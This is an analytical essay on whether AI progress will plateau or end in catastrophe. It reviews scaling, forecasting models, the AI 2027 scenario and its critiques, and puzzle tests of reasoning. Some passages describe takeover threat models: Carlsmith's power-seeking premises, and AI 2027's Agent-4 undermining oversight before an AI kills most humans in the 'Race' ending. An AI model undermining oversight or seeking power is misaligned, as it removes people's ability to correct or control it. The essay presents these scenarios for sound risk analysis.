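# Will AI progress stall or end in sudden catastrophe? The case for underwhelming outcomes

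## What counts as disappointment, what counts as catastrophe, and how to compare them

The current debate about artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly about general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can each handle a wide range of tasks that otherwise need human intelligence, such as writing, programming or diagnosing an illness. These models have improved fast, and observers disagree sharply about what comes next. Some expect a letdown, in which progress slows, good test scores fail to carry over to real work, or the economic effects take decades. Others expect AI to take over most of the work of building better AI within a few years, as in the scenario *AI 2027*, and fear that people will then lose control of it.

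"Disappointment" covers several events that can happen separately. The world can also avoid both disappointment and catastrophe, or suffer some of each.

### How developers build and test AI models

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Developers set the parameters by training. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. With text, it guesses the next word, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly after each error. From 2012 to 2023 most progress came from *scaling*, or using more computing power ("compute"), data and parameters. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes the "scaling laws" behind this practice,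 by which models became predictably more capable as these three inputs grew. These laws are patterns in past data and are not guaranteed to hold.

Developers now also rely heavily on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries tasks and software adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The method works best on *verifiable tasks*, where a computer can check the result, such as code with tests or a formal proof. Much of the argument about a plateau is over whether skill gained on such tasks carries over to work that no program can grade. Hobbs and colleagues report that this skill seems to carry over less well than what models learn in pretraining.

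To compare models, researchers use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A high score can mislead. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark does not imply that a model can build working software. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a computer. Researchers usually measure agents by their *time horizon*, the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. On software tasks in 2025, the best systems had a horizon of roughly two hours at 50% but only about half an hour at 80%.

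### Three kinds of disappointment

A *capability plateau* is a lasting halt or sharp slowdown in the progress of the best AI systems. *Slow diffusion* means that capabilities keep growing, but firms and institutions take years or decades to use them. In medicine, for example, systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training, according to Bengio and colleagues. *Financial disappointment* means that AI investment fails to earn back its cost and funding shrinks, regardless of what the systems can do.

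The three can reinforce one another. A frontier training run cost about $500 million in compute at the start of 2026, and Bengio and colleagues expected the next generation to cost $1–10 billion. If revenue fell short, companies might cut back, and the fivefold yearly growth in training compute would slow. Capability could still rise, because better algorithms get more from the same hardware. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months. At that pace, a laboratory with a frozen budget would get eight times as much from it after two years. Hobbs and colleagues caution that finding better algorithms may itself depend on ever larger experiments, in which case a funding collapse would slow both compute growth and algorithmic progress.

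Whether an outcome is disappointing also depends on the standard used. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, traces this definition to 2016. By that standard, AI as important as the internet would be a disappointment. But *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a sceptic of that kind can consistently expect AI to have very large effects.

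### Catastrophe, and the cases in between

A *sudden catastrophe* is mass death or permanent loss of human control that arrives too fast for society to correct course. People who expect one usually explain the speed by *recursive self-improvement*, a loop in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems. In this account, the loop continues until it produces *superintelligence*, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task.

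People could also lose control gradually. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, and the camp that fears extinction or permanent disempowerment describes both a sudden and a gradual path. In the first, a superintelligent system acts cooperatively and then suddenly takes over. In the second, AI systems replace people in one economic, political and social function after another until people have little control left. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls these paths "decisive" and "accumulative". *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the second idea to everyday conversation with chatbots. It offers its scenario as an illustration and doesn't claim that every system follows it, but it rightly warns that people find gradual harm harder to notice and to trace to a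 cause, which doesn't make the harm any smaller.

Amadori and colleagues also describe a "replacement" camp, which expects AI to automate much of what people do without overturning or ending civilisation. This outcome would be neither a stall nor a catastrophe, so it helps to consider how AI capabilities progress separately from how they affect society.

| Capability path | Little harm | Gradual harm | Sudden harm |
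|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls or slows | Existing systems spread as ordinary tools; investors may lose money | Heavy daily use weakens skills and trust | Someone uses an existing system for a severe attack |
| Continues | Fast technical progress, slow adoption, broad benefits | Institutions hand over decisions piece by piece | A system with uneven abilities causes a disaster in the one field where it excels |
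| Accelerates | Very capable systems stay under control and living standards rise | People cede control as AI replaces them | AI systems take over before anyone can respond |

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* separates the two in much the same way. It groups five futures under three capability paths (slowed, continued, taken off), and outcomes within a path vary with adoption, labour markets and international cooperation. "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption, belongs in the top left of the table. The top right is easier to overlook. A plateau leaves capability at whatever level it has reached, and Sarma and colleagues note that systems well short of human-level generality might already be dangerous in computer security, biology or persuasion.

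### The OECD's four scenarios for 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, adopts four scenarios from the OECD. These scenarios describe AI capability, so they are relevant to whether progress plateaus or accelerates, but only indirectly to diffusion or finance. The time horizons below are Hobbs and colleagues' rough extrapolations to mid-2030 for software tasks at a 50% success rate.

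| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Time horizon | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks of a few hours, unreliably and with much human support | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for well-defined tasks | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators on long digital projects | 24 days | Moore's law (the steady doubling of computing power on chips) |
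| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass humans at cognitive tasks | Over a month | DNA sequencing |

Bengio and colleagues list four possible causes of a stall: diminishing returns from larger training runs and from models trained to reason step by step, limited access to compute or other inputs, a large drop in investment, and a lack of major new algorithms. Hobbs and colleagues add public caution and government policy, which could stop development on purpose or by accident. They also stress that technical progress could stall while investment stays high, so high spending does not prove that capability is still rising.

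The analogy with aircraft shows how mixed such causes can be. Airliner speeds climbed from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off near 500 knots because drag rises steeply close to the speed of sound. Engineers could build faster aircraft, but these were impractical for carrying passengers.

Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities. The experts they consulted mostly described levels of performance that fit "slows" or "continues", expressed low confidence, and considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Hobbs and colleagues also give two reasons to doubt a stall: some useful algorithms will probably turn up by 2030, and scaling would still bring some improvement even if its returns weakened.

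The "stalls" scenario, whose evidence ends in October 2025, caps the time horizon of AI systems at four hours. Sarma and colleagues record that in December 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. A stall at the 2025 level is therefore no longer plausible. A later stall is still possible, since Hobbs and colleagues allow for rapid progress to 2027 followed by a plateau, but it would leave far more capable systems in use than their "stalls" scenario describes.

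### Starting from long odds

Many sceptics start from how often similar things have happened before, rather than from scenarios of what could happen. The estimate this gives, before anyone looks at the details of the case, is called a prior. Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that "crazy things rarely happen", and that a forecast of the largest and fastest transformation in history needs correspondingly strong evidence.

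*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, notes that trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy never exceeded 3% a year, even with the arrival of steam, electricity, computers and the internet. The essay attributes this to bottlenecks. Suppose an economy only writes articles and constructs buildings, with half its effort going to each. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster and people still want both goods in the same proportion, construction takes as long as before, and total output only about doubles. Even if AI sped up nearly everything, the remaining tasks could still limit growth.

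The prior is a good guard against excitement about a single impressive result. It is weaker when a new invention differs from the earlier cases in a relevant way, and one that can itself do research may differ in this way. The essay's record is also mixed. It repeated a judgement that another tenfold increase in training compute was impractical because the hardware would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and companies have since announced investments on that scale. The point about bottlenecks in the wider economy does not depend on that forecast.

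### A chain of steps

Takeover by AI also needs several things to go wrong in sequence. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lays the argument out as a series of premises, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets beside the evidence for each. Simplified to four steps, it runs:

1. Developers build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy and persuasion.
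2. Some of these systems acquire goals that diverge from the intended ones.
3. Some of those seek power in order to achieve their goals.
4. They succeed, to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four happening is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. At 80% per step, it is about 41%. Someone can therefore think each step is likely and still expect the takeover not to happen. A *sudden* catastrophe also requires all this to happen too fast for anyone to step in.

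The multiplication is only valid if each figure is the chance of a step *given* all the earlier ones, and people are poor at imagining that. Carlsmith warns that they tend to treat the premises as less correlated than they are. An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 90% chance of each of the four steps, or safe, with a 10% chance of each. Each step on its own still has a 50% chance. But the chance of all four is half of 0.9⁴ plus half of 0.1⁴, or about 33%, which is about five times the earlier figure.

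The number of steps is also partly a matter of style. If a forecaster splits each of the four steps in two but still gives each one 80%, out of a general reluctance to go higher, the combined probability falls from 41% to 17% although nothing in the world has changed. Carlsmith calls this trap the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term, and adds that squeezing an argument into very few premises can hide real hurdles.

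There may also be other routes to catastrophe. If three independent routes each had a 6% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 17%. Assuming independence may overstate the total, since whatever blocks one route may block the others. Carlsmith treats estimates from the premises as lower bounds because there may be other routes, and puts the overall risk at more than 10% by 2070, though he calls such credences unstable and subjective.

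Sceptics seldom apply the same arithmetic to a plateau. Progress would stop only if pretraining, reinforcement learning and the search for new algorithms all stopped producing gains at about the same time. This is also a conjunction, and the failures can also be correlated, because a collapse of investment would affect all three at once.

### Williams on the limits of scepticism

Williams accepts the argument from priors but is unusually clear about how little it proves. It is an argument against what Williams calls the "superintelligence perspective", which consists of three claims: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale.

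"Responsible AI scepticism", the position Williams leans towards, accepts the direction of AI progress but disputes its pace and size. On this view, self-improvement may go more slowly than its believers expect, superintelligence may be more uneven and less powerful, and society may change more gradually. The position does not dismiss current systems as fancy auto-complete, predict that the technology is about to hit a wall, or assume that human thought has a mysterious ingredient machines could never copy. It also has to account for substantial recent progress. Time horizons on certain software tasks have doubled every three to four months since 2024, and in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

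That is very different from older kinds of doubt. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence, says that nobody knows whether it is possible, and regards recursive self-improvement as a trope from the 1960s. Newport may be right that larger language models will not suffice. But the argument works only if today's methods stop well short of the goal, and each new result of the kind Williams lists makes that harder to assume. Williams's version is compatible with such results, but it rules out much less. Williams admits that none of the sceptical arguments is conclusive, so sceptics must allow that the other side might be right, and collective decisions should reflect this.

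### Why the likelier outcome may deserve less preparation

Even if the sceptics are right about the odds, governments should not necessarily prepare mainly for disappointment. The value of preparation depends on the probability of an outcome, the size of the loss, and the share of that loss that preparation would avert. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that disappointment has an 80% chance and would bring a loss of 10 units, half of it avoidable, while catastrophe has a 2% chance and would bring a loss of 10,000 units, 5% of it avoidable. Preparing for disappointment is then worth 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 = 4 units, and preparing for catastrophe is worth 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.05 = 10. If preparation could avert only 1% of the catastrophic loss, the second figure would fall to 2 and the order would reverse. Anyone who appeals to high stakes therefore also has to show that the proposed measures would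 work.

Sarma and colleagues compare the problem to defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan or a major terrorist attack even if they think it unlikely. They also give the case against preparing too much. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, and badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research without anyone noticing the loss. Taken to extremes, a small chance of catastrophe can justify almost any expense. They suggest looking first for measures that are useful on either view, such as technical expertise inside government, independent testing of AI systems and the tracking of capability trends. If AI progress then reached a plateau, a government that had taken these measures would have lost comparatively little and would be among the first to know that the plateau was real.

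## The AI 2027 scenario and the record of AI forecasts

*AI 2027* (2025) is the most detailed account of a sudden catastrophe. It tells a fictional history of the near future month by month. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, published the scenario, and its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Unlike most warnings of this kind, it gives dates and figures specific enough to test, and its authors have since graded it against events twice.

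### From automated coding to takeover

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the field. In 2025 its agents look impressive in demonstrations but often bungle real tasks. OpenBrain concentrates on systems that can help with AI research. Coding automation increases rapidly in early 2026, and by March 2027 the company has a "superhuman coder", which programs as well as its best engineer but much faster. The coder speeds up research until an AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher, and that AI's work leads to superintelligence before the end of the year. A later review, *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, puts the time from human-level coding to superintelligence at about nine months.

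In *AI 2027*, humans gradually lose control during the same months. OpenBrain becomes a corporation of AIs, with fewer human managers who have less and less influence. One of its systems, Agent-4, begins to undermine oversight and prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. The scenario then has two possible endings. In "Slowdown", people proceed more cautiously and keep more control. In "Race", AI takes over, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because humans are in its way.

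When the scenario came out, its authors' median dates were already later than 2027. In a footnote, they described the scenario as showing "something like our mode", meaning the most likely single year. The median can fall years after the mode when a forecaster thinks a long delay is possible. Kokotajlo gave roughly even odds that 2027 would end without a superhuman coder. *Comments on AI 2027* called the title odd because, by the authors' own medians, events would discredit the warning just before people needed it. Eli Lifland, another author, defended the choice in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any particular one is improbable.

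### What the timeline model extrapolated

The scenario's dates are based on a separate model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic defined this as an AI that can do any coding task in AI research that the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster, and that needs so little computing power that 5% of the company's total could run 30 copies for every human research engineer.

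Their simpler method extends the trend in time horizons that METR had measured. It starts from the 15-minute horizon, at 80% reliability, of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and assumes that the horizon doubles every 4.5 months at first. It then estimates when the horizon will reach a required length, which Jurkovic set at a month and a half of human working time and Lifland at ten years. Lifland's figure was higher because he thought that METR's tasks are easier than real work of the same length. Finally, the model adds a few months for the system to become fast and cheap.

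Lifland preferred a second method, "benchmarks and gaps". Its starting point is AI matching the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering problems, and it estimates how much more progress is needed to reach a superhuman coder. Lifland's median estimates, in months at the 2024 rate of progress, were 18 for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback, 1.4 for handling several projects, 1.7 for specialised skills, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything overlooked. These add up to about three and a half years. The model shortens this time by assuming that improving AI speeds up the research itself.

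Much of this is guesswork about systems that do not exist yet. Professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch, using the same framework, estimated the feedback gap at 18 months instead of 6. The median forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman coder, adjusted for factors outside the models, were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

### Why the shape of the curve moves the date

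Lifland and Jurkovic put the probability of "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, at 40–45%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one is shorter than the last by a fraction a, n doublings take T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a.

As n grows, this sum approaches a ceiling of T/a. With the model's central values, the ceiling is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within four years. If the doubling time stays constant, the sum has no ceiling. The table applies the formula to both forecasters' targets, starting from a 15-minute horizon and leaving out the model's other adjustments.

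| Assumed growth | Months until the horizon is 1.5 working months | Months until it is 10 working years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months (METR's trend for 2019–2025) | 70 | 114 |
| Doubles every 4.5 months | 45 | 73 |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 29 | 37 |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 15% shorter | 24 | 28 |

Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference adds more than two years to the forecast under steady 4.5-month doubling, and four months under the 15% curve. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed curve and very little on how capable the system has to be.

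The early data cannot show which curve is right. Nine months after the start, steady doubling gives a horizon of 60 minutes and the 10% curve gives 65, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements.

### titotal's critique and the authors' replies

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist under the pseudonym titotal, examines the forecasting method and its code. It mainly criticizes the superexponential curve, which reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting point, even if today's AI could only manage tasks lasting a nanosecond. When one reader cut the starting task length in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

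titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. Both fitted almost equally well. One went to infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. A further set of six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, put the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never.

Other objections concerned what the model did with its inputs:

- The "exponential" version also accelerated, because the model added a speed-up from AI-assisted research to every version.
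- Run backwards, that speed-up implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the help that researchers had received from AI was 3–30%.
- Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation did not use it. The forecasters entered their own dates for when AI would master the benchmark.
- A graph that Kokotajlo and another author, Scott Alexander, had shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model.

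Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and conceded several of these points. They agreed that the graph misrepresented the model, withdrew one argument for superexponential growth, and accepted that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary. They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility. They argued that forecasters have to estimate some things without data, and that theirs was the "least bad" model available. Lifland added that even with no built-in acceleration, the model gave a chance above 10% of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

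Lifland's revised model allowed better for diminishing returns to research, which, together with smaller changes, made the two methods' medians 18 and 15 months later. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer to the forecast's web page saying that it relied heavily on intuitive judgement, and a note on a programming error. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast, the model should have made only the extra 0.1 grow, but the code made the whole 1.1 grow. In the forecasters' example, halfway to the superhuman coder, the code gave a multiplier of 3.06 instead of 1.87. The error had made the median about nine months too early.

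titotal was right that the model could not support a date as precise as 2027. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the critique and still defends using such models for practical decisions. The critique is also weaker evidence for a stall than it may seem. Five of titotal's six curves reach at least one forecaster's target within about ten years, and the sixth levels off at a height that titotal called arbitrary.

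### How the dated predictions turned out

Early results fell short of AI 2027's predictions. METR estimated that GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, had an 80% time horizon of about 25 minutes, while the curve the scenario's authors had shared was heading for about four hours by the end of the year. AI 2027 also predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

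Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had assumed. The race was also closer than in the scenario, with the top American company leading by at most two months instead of three to nine. Consumer agents struggled to find wide use, as predicted, while coding agents took off.

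The grade for time horizons depends on which curve is used. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. The second comparison is fairer to the model but proves little, since steady and accelerating growth look alike this early. The forecasters chose the lower figure for the overall pace, when another way of averaging would have given 75% or 84%.

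In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% in August. Part of the rise may come from a change of method, because they dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that AI had missed. They also recorded some clearly failed predictions. The scenario had predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but it had not, and leading American companies were not yet secure against the attackers they were predicted to withstand. The largest error was in the prediction of how much the public would worry about AI.

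Progress at 65–90% of the pace of such an extreme scenario is still very fast. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* calculated that coding agents' time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. City Journal, a magazine published by the Manhattan Institute, was therefore wrong about coding agents when it dismissed *AI 2027* on the grounds that AI progress was already slowing, as research in maturing fields tends to do. Redwood also found no very large jumps, so its analysis gave little support to people who had expected an explosion in 2025.

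### How the authors' own dates moved

The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. When they began writing, the scenario's timing matched Kokotajlo's median, but by mid-2025 that median was 2028. By the end of the year, his median was late 2029 for a slightly weaker milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is reached when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland's median for the same milestone was early 2032.

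Newspapers took this as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline. He and his co-authors answered in January 2026 that they had never been confident of human-level AI in 2027, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*.

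Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts for the Automated Coder earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. New models had kept time horizons on the faster trend, and the annualised revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland's new date fell in the same year he had forecast for a superhuman coder when the scenario came out.

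The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again and relied less on time horizons. Its preferred method uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the present uplift is 2, that the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. If the present uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest credible value, the same calculation gives 2030. This method is much less sensitive to its inputs than the superexponential curve, although the inputs are partly opinion.

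Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate studies would provide, because they chose the inputs for all three forecasts and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Halstead thought the combined model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

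These dates are now conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The project itself urges governments to slow it down, and in July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

### How other forecasters have done

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected progress to be somewhat faster than it was, but other forecasters have often underestimated it. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier questions, mostly about politics and economics) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

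People who follow AI closely have made better forecasts of AI test scores, but not of AI revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey of 421 people. Most worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
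| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, which partly explains the revenue error. Epoch AI estimates that a correct figure would have raised their forecasts to about $19 billion at most, still far too low.

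Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, came third in that survey, but her forecast for 2026 looked too low within weeks. In January 2026 she predicted that the best AI agents would reach a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours. It may never be possible to test that guess precisely, because the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours and Cotra doubted that METR could create enough long tasks to measure later models.

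Forecasts of more distant milestones have also moved earlier. In the largest recent survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken one year before. Sarma and colleagues caution that rewording the question can by itself shift such answers by 10 to 15 years, and that too few long-range forecasts have reached their target dates to show whose methods work.

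Forecasts have also erred in both directions. The State of AI Report, an annual review that has graded its own predictions since 2018, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this a chance of only about 6%. Most of the recent underestimates come from a single period of fast progress, so they are not independent evidence of a permanent bias. They are still strong evidence against forecasts that capabilities would have plateaued by now.

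### From a record on capabilities to a forecast of takeover

Kokotajlo's views on the pace of AI deserve to be taken seriously. In a 2021 essay, before ChatGPT existed, he predicted the boom in chatbots and the use of step-by-step reasoning. This record supports his judgement on the next capability milestone, which is the same sort of question. It is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligent system would turn against people.

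Suppose a reader begins with a 10% chance of fast progress that ends in takeover, 30% for fast progress that stays under control, and 60% for slow progress. The reader then sees several years of benchmark scores and revenue figures that are four times as likely if progress is fast as if it is slow. The three chances become about 18%, 55% and 27%. The chance of takeover has nearly doubled, but the chance of takeover *given* fast progress stays at one in four, because the scores and revenue fit both fast outcomes equally well. Only other evidence can change that figure, such as how AI systems behave when they have a chance to evade oversight.

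In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later, so one year's accuracy could not show which group's long-run forecast was better. Grading the scenario's pace has the same limit. It can show that events are following the predicted path at 75% speed, but not whether they will reach superintelligence or what would happen afterward.

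The choice between the scenario's two endings also depends on how governments, companies and the public react to danger. Forecasters in the AI Futures Project's circle have done worst at predicting these reactions. They expected China to unite its AI projects by mid-2026 and the public to be far more concerned than polls have found. Weaker concern than expected could make a cautious slowdown less likely. These errors also make AI 2027's success in predicting coding agents a poor guide to which ending people would choose.

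## Puzzle tests of planning and consistent reasoning

Forecasts like *AI 2027* extend a trend in what models can do. Some researchers think that, despite this trend, language models imitate the reasoning in their training data but do not reason reliably themselves. If so, progress should stall on long or unfamiliar problems, and AI would be unlikely to automate its own development soon. Puzzles are a good test of this claim because researchers can make them harder in small steps and a program can check every move.

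### The argument that models only imitate reasoning

In *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (June 2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeated an argument he has made since 1998. In his view, neural networks, the type of system behind today's large language models (LLMs), can handle new cases that resemble their training data but tend to break down on cases that don't. A model might therefore solve a well-known puzzle and fail on a variant that is no harder for a person who understood the original.

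Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, makes a similar argument about planning. He has said that ordinary language models do "approximate retrieval", meaning that they adapt plans they have seen before without working out which action has to come first. His group built a benchmark to test this. *PlanBench* (2022), the paper on that benchmark, reports that even GPT-4 failed most of the block-stacking tests.

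The group also disguised the same problems by renaming the actions and relations, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that the best ordinary model solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no ordinary model solved even 5% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early "reasoning model" that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Yet it solved only 23.6% of plain problems that needed at least 20 moves. When the researchers made the goal impossible, it identified the problem as impossible in 27% of cases and produced a complete, necessarily wrong plan in 54%.

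### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested newer reasoning models on four puzzles, which they made harder by adding pieces (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*).

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n discs to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
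| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in line with n |

The Tower of Hanoi drew the most attention because its solutions grow quickly as discs are added. To move the largest of n discs, a player first has to move the other n − 1 onto the spare peg, then move the largest disc once and put the others back on top of it. If M(n) is the fewest moves for n discs, then M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1. One disc takes 1 move, so two take 3, three take 7 and four take 15. In general, n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten need 1,023 and twenty need more than a million.

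Shojaee and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. A simulator replayed the moves, and any attempt with an illegal move counted as a failure.

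On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models often found the right answer early, then went on to explore wrong ones. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models were clearly better. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds dropped to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs.

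Three details made the collapse look like more than fatigue over a long list:

- As the puzzles approached the point of collapse, the reasoning models wrote fewer intermediate tokens, although they had plenty left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit.
- Giving the models a solution method in the prompt did not help. They failed at about the same sizes.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. It failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11, and typically went wrong by about the fourth move.

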